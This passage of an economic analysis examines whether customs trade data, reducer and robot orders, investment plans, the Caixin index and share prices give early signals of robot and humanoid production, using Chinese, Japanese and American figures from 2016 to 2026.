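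Growth within the industrial codes is uneven too. Exports rose by 45.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026 but by only 9.7 percent in March, which implies about 75 percent for January and February. Sales to Brazil rose from about $6 million to $44.7 million and sales to Spain from $2 million to $27.4 million. Together, the two countries accounted for 45 percent of the increase. Exports of painting robots more than tripled, and those of arc welding robots rose by 151 percent. That would fit a few new car plants buying equipment, although the figures don't identify the buyers.

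Imports grew by 8.3 percent, and 71.9 percent of them came from Japan. The total combines a 25 percent fall in imports of handling robots for chip factories with a 25 percent rise in imports of all other industrial robots. If a single factory project or a pause in chip investment can move the total for finished robots this much, even more caution is needed with data from a customs code that covers both robot gears and ship gears.

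### A first customs count of humanoids

China added three robot lines to its tariff schedule on 1 January 2026, one for "intelligent bionic robots" and two for cleaning robots. Pandaily's *China Adds Multiple New Robot Tariff Codes in 2026 Tariff Adjustment* (2025) lists the standard import duty on bionic robots as zero. The bionic robot line, 8479.8970, could provide a monthly count of humanoid exports that doesn't depend on market research firms.

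Gasgoo's *China's Robot Exports Reach Nearly 20 Billion Yuan in First Five Months* reports exports of more than 8,000 bionic robots from January to May. Based on half-year counts, worldwide humanoid shipments over those months were probably between 16,000 and 18,000. If all the exports were humanoids, about half of the world's new humanoids left China. But the category's name suggests that it also includes robot dogs, in which case that share would be much smaller.

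Customs had no separate line for humanoids in 2025, so the first like-for-like growth rates will come in early 2027. The reported 210 percent rise in humanoid exports in the first quarter of 2026 must use some other comparison. The code's first six digits, 8479.89, also cover a broad group of machines that have no category of their own, so other countries' import records will not show humanoids separately unless those countries create a similar line.

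Gasgoo also reports that China exported about 70,000 industrial robots in the same five months, which allows a rough estimate of apparent consumption. Chinese factories made about 430,000 industrial robots in that time, based on the four-month total and the growth rate for the half-year. If imports continued at their first-quarter pace, they were worth roughly $590 million, or about 24,000 robots at an assumed $25,000 each.

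430,000 + 24,000 − 70,000 = 384,000 robots

China would then have absorbed more robots in five months than the 354,000 the International Federation of Robotics counted as installed there in all of 2025. Most of the difference must come from the statistics bureau's broader count, although some robots may also still be in stock. The growth rate of apparent consumption is more useful than its level, as long as the definitions stay the same.

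### When two countries record the same trade

Each shipment appears in both the exporter's and the importer's records, so one country's figures can be used to check the other's. China exported $24.9 million of industrial robots to the United States in the first quarter of 2026, by the Beijing university's nine codes. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Global Industrial Robot Trade* (2026) reports that these exports rose by 66 percent in the second quarter, which would bring them to about $41 million. The same analysis puts American imports of industrial robots at $551 million in that quarter, with 6 percent from China. That share is about $33 million, a fifth less than the estimate from China's export data.

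Both records could be right despite the gap. Silverado and the university may include different codes, and the two customs services may classify the same machine differently. Shipping time also matters when trade is growing fast, because a robot that leaves Shanghai in mid-June may not reach an American port until July.

Chinese and Japanese records of the same trade can differ for two more reasons. Both countries normally include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not exports, so the importer's figure should be somewhat higher. Goods that travel through Hong Kong can appear in Japan's records as exports to Hong Kong, while China records them as imports from Japan. Growth can still be measured if the gap between the two records is steady, but a sudden change in the gap is a reason to distrust both until the cause is clear.

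### Trade can change without a change in robot building

China's imports of industrial robots fell by 41.1 percent in the first eleven months of 2024, yet the federation counted slightly more installations there than in 2023. Chinese makers had taken over part of the market, so the fall in imports was a misleading sign of demand. Imports rose by 11.1 percent in 2025, when Chinese makers' share of installations slipped slightly. Reducer imports could mislead in the same way, and for longer, because robot makers that approve a domestic supplier seldom have a reason to switch back.

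Rising exports of parts can mean that assembly is moving abroad. Vietnam has been the largest buyer of Chinese robots for five years, and the guide on the Ministry of Commerce's website attributes the demand there largely to manufacturers relocating production. If robot makers also moved production to Vietnam, they would order Chinese reducers for their plants there. China's reducer exports would rise and its robot output would slow, even if the world built the same number of robots.

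Parts can also cross borders twice. In 2025 about $166 million of China's robot exports, 9.5 percent of the total, came from factories that import materials or parts under customs supervision and then export the product. The imported parts in these robots indicate demand in the country that buys the finished robot rather than in China.

A threatened tariff brings purchases forward. American robot imports in the second quarter of 2026 were 23 percent higher than in the first and the highest since 2022. J.P. Morgan had considered tariffs on imported robotics possible, so buyers had a motive to hurry. News in August gave them more reason. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a bulletin by Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre, reported on 3 August that Chinese-made humanoids might face an American ban, and on 31 August it cited foreign reports of a planned 7.5 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

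By Silverado's figures, American imports rose by about $103 million between the two quarters. If imports from China grew by 66 percent, like China's recorded exports, they contributed only about $13 million of that. Fear of measures against China alone therefore can't explain much of the surge, though fear of a tariff on robots from every country could. Imports in later months will be the best evidence, because a drop would point to early buying rather than a lasting rise in demand.

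### The magnet controls of 2025

On 4 April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements and for certain products made with them. The rule covers neodymium magnets that contain dysprosium or terbium, which help a magnet keep its strength in a hot motor. Compact robot joints often need such magnets. Exporters had to apply to the Ministry of Commerce and state who would use the goods and for what purpose, and shipments stopped while they waited for approval.

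China has a separate tariff line for rare earth magnets, 8505.1110, so the effect was easy to see. Exports fell from about 2,600 tonnes in April 2025 to 1,200 in May, roughly a quarter of the May 2024 level. They recovered to 3,200 tonnes in June, 5,600 in July and 6,100 in August as officials issued more licences.

Demand for robots had almost nothing to do with the fall or recovery in magnet exports. If a humanoid contains 3 kilograms of magnets, the 16,000 built in 2025 needed 48 tonnes, less than 1 percent of exports in August alone. Cars, wind turbines and electronics use far more. The customs figures did show within weeks that foreign motor makers might soon run out of a part they could not easily replace.

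Tesla's Optimus is the best-known case among robot makers, but the effect Elon Musk reported is hard to isolate. Tesla halted parts purchases in mid-June 2025, just as magnet exports were starting to recover, so lower purchases that summer could have resulted from the licences, the redesign or both.

Robot makers in China could buy magnets at home without an export licence, and the country's output of industrial robots grew by 29.8 percent in the first nine months of 2025. A trade restriction can thus make a part scarce enough to limit robot production in one country while it remains plentiful in another. If the rules treat complete motors more leniently than loose magnets, foreign companies also have a reason to buy the motors from China instead. Exports would then move from heading 8505 (magnets) to heading 8501 (motors), and the magnet figures would exaggerate the shortage.

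China announced much broader controls in October 2025, then suspended them until 10 November 2026 after talks with the United States. It left the April 2025 licensing rules in place. Buyers who fear that the broader controls will return have a reason to stockpile magnets before that date, so a jump in magnet exports in autumn 2026 would be weak evidence of a robot boom. Motor makers' order books would be a better guide, because a company can stockpile magnets without taking more orders for motors.

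## Orders, backlogs and investment reported by companies

Suppliers usually receive an order for a reducer months before it appears in production statistics, which record it when it is made, or in customs records, which record it when it crosses a border. Some suppliers publish the value of new orders every quarter, including Harmonic Drive Systems, the Japanese maker of strain wave reducers. *2027年３月期 第１四半期決算短信〔日本基準〕(連結)* (2026) gives the company's figures for April to June 2026.

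| Measure | Value (billion yen) | Change on the year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 24.1 | +55.7% | New purchases that customers committed to |
| Backlog on 30 June | 29.5 | +45.6% | Orders not yet delivered |
| Production | 17.1 | +20.9% | Output, valued at sales prices |
| Sales | 16.7 | +23.6% | Deliveries |

Orders change first, then the company buys materials and starts work, and production and sales change last. Between the end of March and the end of June, the amount it owed suppliers for purchases rose by 26.5 percent and its stock of half-finished goods rose by 15.8 percent. It attributes both increases to higher orders. In its breakdown of sales by use, the company names the industries that bought more or less but gives no amounts.

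The book-to-bill ratio is new orders divided by sales in the same period. A supplier that receives orders worth 12 billion yen and delivers goods worth 10 billion has a ratio of 1.2, and its backlog grows by 2 billion. The ratio can also rise in a slump. If orders then fall to 9 billion and sales to 7 billion, it climbs to almost 1.3, so it needs to be read alongside order growth. Harmonic Drive Systems had a ratio of 1.45 in April to June 2026, and its orders were growing fast.

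Dividing the backlog by monthly sales gives a rough waiting time. For reducers sold in Japan and nearby Asian countries other than China, the wait was 2.9 months in June 2026, up from 2.4 a year earlier. Deliveries of these reducers should therefore rise about three months after orders do.

### A jump in orders at Harmonic Drive Systems

The table below covers five quarters for the company. It draws on the August 2026 results, the company's annual report for the year to March 2026 and Harmonic Drive Systems' *Consolidated Financial Results for the Six Months Ended September 30, 2025* (2025). The figures for October to March are estimates calculated backward from the June 2026 backlog.

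| Period | Orders (billion yen) | Sales (billion yen) | Book-to-bill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 15.5 | 13.5 | 1.15 |
| July–September 2025 | 14.0 | 14.3 | 0.98 |
| October 2025–March 2026 (two quarters) | About 33 | 31.7 | About 1.05 |
| April–June 2026 | 24.1 | 16.7 | 1.45 |

Orders grew slowly until March and then jumped. The company attributes this mainly to a large order for surgical robots in North America and investment in advanced chips for generative AI. The surgical order probably falls under "mechatronic products", which are mostly actuators and their controllers. North American orders for these products rose from 1.0 to 4.4 billion yen, accounting for 39 percent of the total increase. Without them, the company's orders would have risen by 36 percent and its book-to-bill ratio would have been 1.28.

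That is still a strong quarter, and orders from industrial robot makers rose in Japan and Europe. But the accounts don't show how much of the remaining increase came from robot makers and how much from makers of chip equipment.

The company's reducer orders in China, the world's largest robot market, fell by 31.8 percent in April to September 2025 and by 27.8 percent in April to June 2026, while China's output of industrial robots grew by more than 25 percent. An analyst who relied on these orders would have wrongly concluded that the market was shrinking.

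European orders were a better guide. Reducer orders rose by 39.4 percent in April to September 2025, while reducer sales grew by only 3.5 percent. Sales growth had reached 16.7 percent by April to June 2026, three or four quarters later, but this was still less than half the earlier growth in orders.

Cancellations have been rare. Customers cancelled orders worth 333 million yen in April to September 2025, about 1 percent of new orders, and at most 50 million yen in April to June 2026. This is only weak evidence against duplicate ordering, because buyers who have placed duplicate orders tend to cancel them when parts become plentiful again.

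In August the company raised its sales forecast for the year to March 2027 from 68 billion yen (Quartr, *Harmonic Drive Systems (6324) Q4 2026 earnings summary*, 2026) to 74.5 billion, which is 25 percent more than the year before. Management evidently expects to deliver most of the new orders within the year.

### What became of the humanoid target

In November 2025 Harmonic Drive Systems told analysts that it had booked about 1.3 billion yen of humanoid orders in July to September. It expected 2.5 billion yen for the year to March 2026 and two or three times as much, or 5 to 7.5 billion yen, the year after. Even the top of that range was below the company's earlier target of 10 billion yen in humanoid sales by the year to March 2027. *This Japanese stock is surging on positive outlook for humanoid robot orders* reports that the company had more than 15 potential humanoid customers and that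 American clients were ordering parts for prototypes.

The humanoid orders, worth 1.3 billion yen, were about 9 percent of all orders in a quarter when total orders fell slightly below sales. At $224 per reducer and 150 yen to the dollar, that amount would buy about 39,000 reducers, enough for 2,800 robots with 14 each. The actual number of robots is probably smaller, since prototype parts cost more and some customers may have bought complete actuators.

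Seven months later the company replaced its plan for 2024 to 2026 with one that runs to the year ending March 2031, in which "AI robots" are one of three priorities, alongside aerospace and defence and electric mobility. In its annual report, filed in June 2026, the company describes the market for AI robots as still in its infancy and acknowledges that they are entering use at a different pace from the one it assumed in May 2024. It still expects growth in the medium to long term.

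The August results contain no figure for humanoids and do not list them among the reasons for the jump in orders. The company's accounts therefore do not show whether it received the expected 2.5 billion yen, or whether humanoid orders have since doubled.

Harmonic Drive Systems was cautious even though world shipments of humanoids nearly quadrupled in the meantime. This is probably because Chinese companies make most humanoids and can buy reducers at home, and because some of their designs use planetary gears instead. Humanoid orders at Harmonic Drive Systems are mainly evidence about American and Japanese projects, many of which are still at the prototype stage.

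### Nabtesco, Leaderdrive and makers of motors

Orders at Nabtesco, the Japanese company best known for RV reducers, rose by 33.1 percent to 198.5 billion yen in the first half of 2026, according to Quartr's *Nabtesco (6268) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Its operating profit and margin imply sales of about 166 billion yen, which gives a book-to-bill ratio of about 1.2. The company also raised its full-year sales forecast by 5.2 percent. But these figures cover the whole group, which also makes train brakes, aircraft equipment and automatic doors, so the rise in orders could reflect a boom in heavy factory arms or a few large railway contracts.

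Leaderdrive depends much more on robots. Humanoid Guide's *Leaderdrive harmonic reducers surge as humanoid demand lifts shares* reports that the company's revenue grew by 47 percent in 2025 and its net profit more than doubled. *零部件兑现收入，主机厂放量加快*, by the Chinese broker Huayuan Securities (2026), puts Leaderdrive's revenue from robot parts at 423 million yuan, up 52.6 percent, almost twice the growth rate of China's industrial robot output in the same year.

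Part of the difference may be business that Leaderdrive took from Harmonic Drive Systems. The Japanese company's reducer sales in China fell by about 800 million yen in April to September 2025, or about 75 million yuan at an annual rate. Leaderdrive's robot revenue grew by 146 million yuan over the year. If Leaderdrive won all of that lost business at the same prices, it would explain about half of the growth. At the lower prices typical of Chinese reducers, it would explain less, and the rest would have to come from new demand or other competitors.

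Motor makers that report robot sales separately show very different growth rates. Kinco, which makes joint motors and their drive electronics, had robot revenue of 371 million yuan, up 74.6 percent, according to Huayuan Securities. Much of this revenue comes from mobile and industrial robots. Moons', a larger motor maker, reported that its sales of control motors and drives for robots grew only about 22 percent. Rapid growth at one company can easily reflect a new customer or product, so neither figure is a reliable measure of the whole market.

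Revenue from humanoids alone is still tiny at most Chinese suppliers:

| Company | Robot products | Revenue in 2025 (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Changying Precision | Precision parts for humanoids | 100 |
| Wuzhou Xinchun | Bearings and screws | 16 |
| Zhenyu Technology | Roller screws and linear actuators | About 15 |
| Tuopu | Actuators | 14 |

Changying delivered about 690,000 parts for humanoid robots, at an average of 145 yuan each. About 80 percent went to overseas customers, so its deliveries may be a signal of humanoid production outside China. Tuopu's actuator revenue grew by only 1.2 percent in a year when humanoid shipments multiplied.

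All these Chinese figures measure sales rather than orders, and they come from annual reports published the following spring. By then, the statistics bureau has already released its count of robots built in the year the reports cover.

### Orders for finished robots

Robot makers also report orders, which might make parts orders unnecessary as an early signal. The English edition of the Japan Robot Association's table, *Production and Shipments of Manipulators and Robots by Applications* (2026), lists orders and production in separate rows. In April to June 2026, orders rose by 19.3 percent to 57,695 machines, while production grew by 11.4 percent.

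The value of orders rose by 40 percent, but machines that place electronic components on circuit boards accounted for 72 percent of that increase. These machines move mostly in straight lines and need few precision reducers. The Japan Robot Association also publishes a series for manipulating robots, such as jointed arms and gantry robots. That series matches the market for robot parts much more closely.

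| Quarter | Orders (billion yen) | Growth on the year | Production (billion yen) | Growth on the year | Orders divided by production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 116.5 | 21% | 119.2 | 19% | 0.98 |
| April–June 2025 | 124.0 | 19% | 115.8 | 11% | 1.07 |
| July–September 2025 | 125.7 | 18% | 121.2 | 19% | 1.04 |
| October–December 2025 | 139.9 | 21% | 130.3 | 24% | 1.07 |
| January–March 2026 | 154.8 | 33% | 139.7 | 17% | 1.11 |
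| April–June 2026 | 146.8 | 18% | 124.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

Orders and production both grew by roughly a fifth through most of 2025, so orders added little information. Order growth then jumped to 33 percent in early 2026. Production growth did not rise within a quarter but slowed to 7 percent. Over the first half of 2026, members received 38 billion yen more in orders than they produced, which is almost a month of work. Customers may have asked for later delivery, or members may have lacked parts or staff. If the orders are firm, production should speed up in the second half of the year.

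Reducer orders did not signal this jump in advance. In April to September 2025, Harmonic Drive Systems' reducer orders in its Japanese segment rose by 22 percent, close to the 18 percent growth in Japanese robot orders. The company's total orders grew only modestly over the winter. Its Japanese reducer orders rose by 51 percent in April to June 2026, one quarter after the jump in robot orders.

This sequence makes sense if robot makers wait for customer orders before they buy parts. For example, a car plant orders 200 robots, and the robot maker then orders 1,200 reducers. Parts orders come first only when robot makers build ahead of demand, as many humanoid companies do. However, the sequence comes from only one episode, and orders for chip equipment make the reducer figures harder to interpret.

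The robot figures also come out sooner, within four weeks of the quarter's end, while Harmonic Drive Systems took more than five weeks to publish its results. Reducer orders would have to change at least a week and a half before robot orders for an observer to see both changes at the same time.

For Japanese factory robots, robot orders already provide most of the warning that parts orders could provide. Parts orders can add more where there is no good data series on robot orders, as is the case for Chinese robot makers and most humanoid start-ups.

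The Japanese table also helps show where demand is coming from. In April to June 2026, exports of robots for welding, a common job in car plants, fell by 15 percent in units, and shipments to Japan's own car industry fell by 11 percent. Exports of machines for mounting electronic components rose by 41 percent in value, and Japanese makers of electronic parts bought 37 percent more robots and related machines. This pattern of growth looks like an electronics investment boom, and Harmonic Drive Systems' orders from the chip industry are further evidence of one.

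### How much robots contribute to gear sales

Interact Analysis's estimates cover more of the market than any single supplier's accounts. They indicate that makers of industrial robots, including collaborative robots designed to work beside people, still spent less on precision gears in 2025 than in 2023, when they spent $1.0 billion. Mou also gives figures for mobile robots and humanoids, and the shares and growth rates she reports can be used to estimate sales to all other buyers.

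| Buyers of precision gears | 2024 (million dollars) | 2025 (million dollars) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of industrial robots | 790 | 878 | 88 |
| Makers of mobile robots | 136 | 169 | 33 |
| Makers of humanoids | 16 | About 80 | 64 |
| All other industries | About 2,040 | About 2,090 | About 50 |

Humanoid makers bought only 2.5 percent of the gears but accounted for more than a quarter of the market's growth. Without them, the market would have grown by 5.7 percent instead of 7.8 percent. That difference is too small to notice without a breakdown by buyer.

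Sales to makers of industrial robots rose by 11 percent in 2025, the same rate as world robot installations. In 2024, sales had changed by a larger percentage than installations. The closer match in 2025 fits Harmonic Drive Systems' statement in November 2025 that robot makers had finished almost three years of running down stocks.

Interact Analysis bases these estimates on extensive surveys of gearbox manufacturers. Such surveys depend on manufacturers knowing where their products end up, which is difficult when they sell through distributors. The analysts also have to estimate sales for companies that do not answer. Gears that a humanoid maker produces for its own robots generate no sales, so they may be missing from the estimates.

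The firm's figures of $80 million in gear sales and 10,000 humanoids produced imply $8,000 of gears per robot, the same as in 2024. In June 2026 the firm doubled its production figure to more than 20,000. If the gear estimate came from suppliers' answers, the revision doesn't affect it, and each robot contained only about $4,000 of bought gears. If the firm had multiplied the number of robots by an assumed gear cost per robot, the $80 million should have doubled as well.

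Revenue figures also don't separate price from volume. Mou reports that some makers of food and packaging machines now choose cheaper, "good-enough" gears, which lowers average prices. If robot makers do the same, they could use many more gears without a visible increase in revenue. The estimates are also annual, so a surge that began in January 2025 first appeared in them in February 2026.

### Investment in new plants

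Spending on new factories is the earliest signal companies give, because suppliers commit the money a year or more before a factory ships its first part. But percentage increases in investment can overstate how much a company is expanding. Harmonic Drive Systems invested 5.8 billion yen in the year to March 2026, up 55 percent and close to the 6.1 billion that Quartr reported it had planned. Yet the book value of its buildings, machines and other property fell from 46.0 to 45.3 billion yen over the year, and to 44.5 billion by June. The company was investing too little to offset depreciation, so the increase is not evidence of a major expansion.

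Schaeffler's plan for strain wave reducers is more ambitious. The Robot Report's *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027* (2026) says that the company has finished extensive tests and will be ready to manufacture at scale in 2027, first in Germany and later in other regions. Its pressing process should save more than 75 percent of the material. Schaeffler has not named a production volume or a customer. Its past output of about 200,000 of these reducers a year would be enough for about 14,000 humanoids with 14 each.

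The announcement shows that a large, experienced manufacturer considers the humanoid market worth preparing for, but not that robot makers have ordered anything. Schaeffler already makes similar gears for cars and can probably adjust its output to demand, so it risks less than a company that builds an entire factory for humanoids.

Chinese suppliers plan to spend more. Huayuan Securities lists seven projects in Thailand for actuators, screws and structural parts, costing about 2.85 billion yuan in total. Tuopu intends to invest about 200 million yuan in actuators there, 14 times its actuator revenue in 2025. If the plants open on time and the suppliers find customers, supply will grow quickly.

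But these companies also have reasons to build in Thailand that are unrelated to total demand. They want to be close to foreign customers and to protect themselves against trade barriers. A Thai factory may therefore take over orders that a Chinese one would have filled. Most of the projects were still plans in May 2026, and companies can shrink or postpone them at little cost until they order the machines.

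### Caixin's Robotics Industry Index

The Chinese business news company Caixin publishes a monthly index meant to summarise the state of the country's robot industry. According to Caixin's *China’s Robotics Industry Index Rises 6.4%* (2026), it reached 125.1 in May 2026, compared with 100 for its base year, 2024. It has three parts:

| Part of the index | May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labour | 161.2 |
| Capital | 130.8 |
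| Technology | 109.6 |

The three values come from a digest that Caixin marks as AI-generated, so they may contain errors. Their simple average is 134. If the index is an average of the three, Caixin must give more weight to technology, the lowest value.

Hiring and investment could in principle rise before production does, because a company needs workers and machines before it can build more robots. The index is also published quickly. The May figure appeared on 8 June, about a week before the statistics bureau usually publishes monthly robot output.

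The index has so far been a poor measure of robot building. In May 2026 it was 4.7 percent lower than a year earlier, although industrial robot output grew by 28 percent in the first half of the year. It was only 25 percent above its 2024 base, while robot output was almost 70 percent higher than two years before. That level included a 6.4 percent rise in May alone, which Caixin attributes to exports and hiring while investment cooled. Because its base is 2024, the index has also not yet covered a full cycle of boom and slump.

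The underlying data also need checking. The digest gives China's industrial robot exports for January to May as 52,000, but Gasgoo reported about 70,000, perhaps because Gasgoo included more customs codes. The index is best used as a reason to look at hiring and investment separately for early signs of a robot build-out.

### Share prices and announced orders

Share prices can respond to a large order faster than any statistic, because investors who hear of it can buy the supplier's shares the same day. Humanoid Guide describes parts suppliers as an increasingly visible proxy for robot production. This looks reasonable for Leaderdrive, whose shares rose by 40 percent in a year and whose revenue rose by 47 percent.

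Share prices in the wider market can diverge sharply from business activity. Huayuan Securities tracks 226 companies linked to humanoids, most of which earn their money from cars, machinery or electronics. Share prices of the mainland-listed companies doubled in 2025, while the companies' combined revenue grew by 8.2 percent and their profits by 1.8 percent. In the first quarter of 2026 the shares fell by 9 percent, even though humanoid shipments were growing rapidly. The broker links the fall to Tesla's delay in presenting its new Optimus.

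Harmonic Drive Systems' shares were just as unstable. Google Finance's *Harmonic Drive Systems Inc* shows a range of 2,420 to 9,150 yen over the year to September 2026, and a price of about 200 times annual earnings. At that level, most of the price reflects profits that investors expect many years from now. A change in interest rates or a small change in those expectations can move the shares more than a good quarter of orders.

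Announced orders are also weak evidence, because they may cover several years, include options or depend on a product that does not work yet. IDC's estimate of cumulative humanoid orders for 2025 was about twice its count of shipments, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of the unshipped robots buyers are obliged to take. Orders in a company's accounts are firmer, because they are commitments from customers and the backlog shrinks if a customer cancels.

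Production targets are even less reliable. According to Huayuan Securities, Elon Musk said in January 2025 that he expected Tesla to build several thousand Optimus robots that year, ten times as many in 2026 and at least 500,000 in 2027. Tesla missed the 2025 target by a wide margin and postponed the start of its new production line to the end of 2026. A supplier that prepared for Musk's schedule would have reported large plans but very few sales.

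Robot makers also have a motive to announce large numbers, because many are raising money. Huayuan Securities lists eleven Chinese companies preparing to go public. It cites an estimate that humanoid companies raised 68.1 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, about 44 times the value of China's humanoid market in 2025. With that much money, they can order parts for thousands of robots before finding buyers.

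## Whether component orders led earlier robot cycles

Japan's robot industry went through two booms and two slumps between 2016 and 2024. Orders for strain wave reducers tripled before collapsing in 2018, then rose past their earlier peak in 2021 and began to fall again. Comparing the timing of these swings with that of robot output shows how much warning an observer would have had, and the size of the swings shows how wrong a forecast based on reducer orders could have been.

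### How economists test a leading indicator

In the 1930s and 1940s Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell, of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, dated the peaks and troughs of hundreds of economic series to find those that regularly turned before the economy did. Geoffrey Moore later refined their criteria, and the Conference Board, a business research group, applies similar ones to its index of leading indicators. A useful series turns before its target by a similar interval each time and seldom turns when the target does not. Its publisher also releases it quickly and revises it little.

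A lead correlation uses every quarter instead of only the turning points. An analyst correlates growth in reducer orders with growth in robot output in the same quarter, then one quarter later, two quarters later and so on. If the correlation is strongest at three quarters, the estimated lead is three quarters.

A Granger test checks whether reducer orders help predict robot output. The analyst first forecasts robot output from its own past values, then adds past reducer orders and sees whether the forecast errors shrink by more than chance would explain. Reducer orders would pass the test even without causing robot output if both responded to car makers' investment plans and the orders responded sooner.

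Both methods need more history than the robot industry has. A Granger test that uses four past quarters of each series estimates nine coefficients, including a constant. Six years of data contain 24 quarters, but the test can use only 20 because the first four lack a full year of earlier data. Neighbouring quarters of the same boom also add little independent evidence, so the number of turning points is a better guide to the effective sample size.

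With so few turning points, a series can appear to lead robot output by chance. An unrelated series with an even chance of turning before robot output each time has a one in eight chance of doing so three times in a row. If an analyst tried ten unrelated series, the chance that at least one would lead all three times is 74 percent (1 − (7/8)¹⁰). The record therefore supports little more than a plain comparison of dates and sizes at one important supplier.

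### Six years of reducer orders

Until 2022, Harmonic Drive Systems announced its quarterly orders in separate notices to the stock exchange, including *第1四半期受注高・売上高実績（単体）について* (2017) and *2022年３月期 第２四半期受注高・売上高実績（単体）に関するお知らせ* (2021). The table below uses these notices. Some values were calculated from cumulative totals or growth rates in them.

| Orders (billion yen) | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
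|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| 2017 | 13.9 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 16.9 |
| 2018 | 18.1 | 9.5 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| 2019 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 2020 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| 2021 | 12.9 | 18.4 | 21.5 | 19.2 |
| 2022 | 13.1 | – | – | – |

These figures cover only the Japanese parent company and include orders from makers of chip equipment, flat-panel equipment and other machines. Industrial robots appear to have accounted for a little over half of the parent's sales, judging by a breakdown from Harmonic Drive Systems (2020).

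Harmonic Drive Systems' notices became less timely. It published its figures for January to March 2018 ten days after the quarter ended, more than two weeks sooner than the Japan Robot Association usually publishes its own, but by 2021 it was taking about six weeks. In August 2022 it ended the notices and moved the parent-company figures to its website, explaining that results for the whole group had become more representative.

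At least one order notice contained a serious error. In April 2019, Harmonic Drive Systems reported that orders for the past year were 45.7 percent of the previous year's, but the yen amounts give 33.5 percent. Dividing twelve months of orders by only nine months of the year before gives the printed ratio. A reader who trusted it would have thought orders had fallen 54 percent instead of 67 percent.

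### The boom of 2017

In January to March 2017, the company received reducer orders worth $76.9 million from industrial robot makers, more than twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to The Robot Report. Its total orders in April to June were 179 percent higher than a year earlier and about 2.15 times its sales that quarter.

The company could not keep up with demand, even after it added production lines and a second shift, and delivery times lengthened. At a trade show in September 2017, its executives said output was 95,000 units a month and would rise to 115,000 immediately. Two new plants, one in Japan and one in the United States, would raise monthly output to 400,000 by 2020 at a cost of $300 million. Four rivals, including Nabtesco, were expanding to win the customers the company could not serve.

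The company's later figures suggest that customers had brought many purchases forward during the shortage, though it did not report duplicate orders. Orders averaged 35.5 billion yen a year over the three years to March 2020, a period that included both the boom and the slump. That was only 4 percent more than in the year to March 2017.

Reducer orders nearly tripled in spring 2017, which would have been far too high a forecast for robot output over the following year. Members of the Japan Robot Association produced robots and related machines worth 184 billion yen in April to June 2018, 6.2 percent more than a year earlier. Foreign robot makers also buy these reducers, but world sales of industrial robots rose by just 6 percent in 2018, to 422,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2019).

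### The fall of 2018 and 2019

In April to June 2018, orders at Harmonic Drive Systems fell 47 percent from the previous quarter, and the company's book-to-bill ratio fell from about 1.7 to below 0.8. In the same three months, the association's members received 3.8 percent more robot orders than a year earlier. Their orders then fell 13 percent in July to September, so reducer orders started falling roughly one quarter before robot orders.

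Robot shipments held up longer still:

| Quarter | Reducer orders (billion yen) | Change on the year | Japanese robot shipments (billion yen) | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2018 | 18.1 | +31% | 189.0 | – |
| April–June 2018 | 9.5 | −47% | 188.0 | – |
| July–September 2018 | 6.2 | −58% | 186.1 | – |
| October–December 2018 | 4.1 | −76% | 181.3 | +1% |
| January–March 2019 | 2.8 | −85% | 167.6 | −11% |
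| April–June 2019 | 2.8 | −70% | 158.0 | −16% |
| July–September 2019 | 3.1 | −50% | 175.9 | −5% |
| October–December 2019 | 4.8 | +17% | 160.5 | −12% |

The Harmonic Drive Systems notice of 13 July 2018 would have given about nine months' warning of the clear decline in shipments that appeared in the association's figures for January to March 2019. This is the best evidence that reducer orders can lead robot output.

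Reducer orders were a poor guide to the size of the decline in robot shipments. Quarterly reducer orders fell by 85 percent from their peak to their lowest point, while robot shipments fell by 16 percent. In 2019, shipments by all Japanese makers fell by 13.8 percent in value and 18.8 percent in units, according to the Japan Robot Association's *Orders, Production and Shipments of Manipulators and Robots by Applications*.

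Harmonic Drive Systems attributed the fall in orders to weaker investment in China and a reaction to the previous year's surge. China and South Korea both bought fewer robots in 2018, but growth in Japan, the United States and Germany more than made up for it. The company's orders therefore mainly reflected a swing in demand in two countries, while the world market was still growing.

Harmonic Drive Systems' sales moved much later than its orders. In May 2018, just after orders had peaked, the company forecast group sales of 68.5 billion yen for the year to March 2019. Actual sales were 67.8 billion yen, up 25 percent from the year before, although the parent company's orders fell by two-thirds. The backlog and new machines kept deliveries high. Sales then fell 45 percent the following year. Reducer sales or production would have given an analyst almost no warning of the slump.

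Harmonic Drive Systems added capacity while its orders were collapsing. The value of the group's buildings, machines and other property rose by 38 percent between March and September 2018. Its operating profit fell by 94.7 percent in April to December 2019, according to its *2020年３月期 第３四半期決算短信* (2020). The company seems never to have completed the expansion announced in 2017, since its Japanese plants could still make only 150,000 units a month in 2021.

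### Nabtesco and makers of motors

Nabtesco's orders began to recover at nearly the same time as those of Harmonic Drive Systems but changed far less. In January to March 2019, Nabtesco's orders for precision reducers rose 10 percent from the previous quarter, the first increase in five quarters, according to a transcript of a Nabtesco results call. They were still 18 percent lower than a year earlier, while orders at Harmonic Drive Systems were 85 percent lower. If the transcript is accurate, Nabtesco's orders had been falling since the start of 2018, one quarter longer than those of Harmonic Drive Systems.

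The contrast probably reflects the two companies' customers. Nabtesco blamed the slump on weak investment by car makers, who use the heavy arms that need RV reducers. Harmonic Drive Systems also depended on electronics and chip equipment. A lead or swing measured at one reducer maker may therefore not apply to another.

In January to March 2019, North American suppliers shipped only 1.8 percent fewer motors than a year earlier, while shipments of electronic drives were flat and those of actuators and mechanical systems fell by 8.9 percent, according to The Robot Report. Vision Systems Design's *RIA reports Q1 2019 robot orders and shipping numbers down* (2019) records a 3.5 percent fall in the number of robots ordered in the region. Motors go into many machines besides robots, so total motor shipments gave no early warning of the drop in robot orders and did not exaggerate it.

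### The surge of 2021 and the slump that followed

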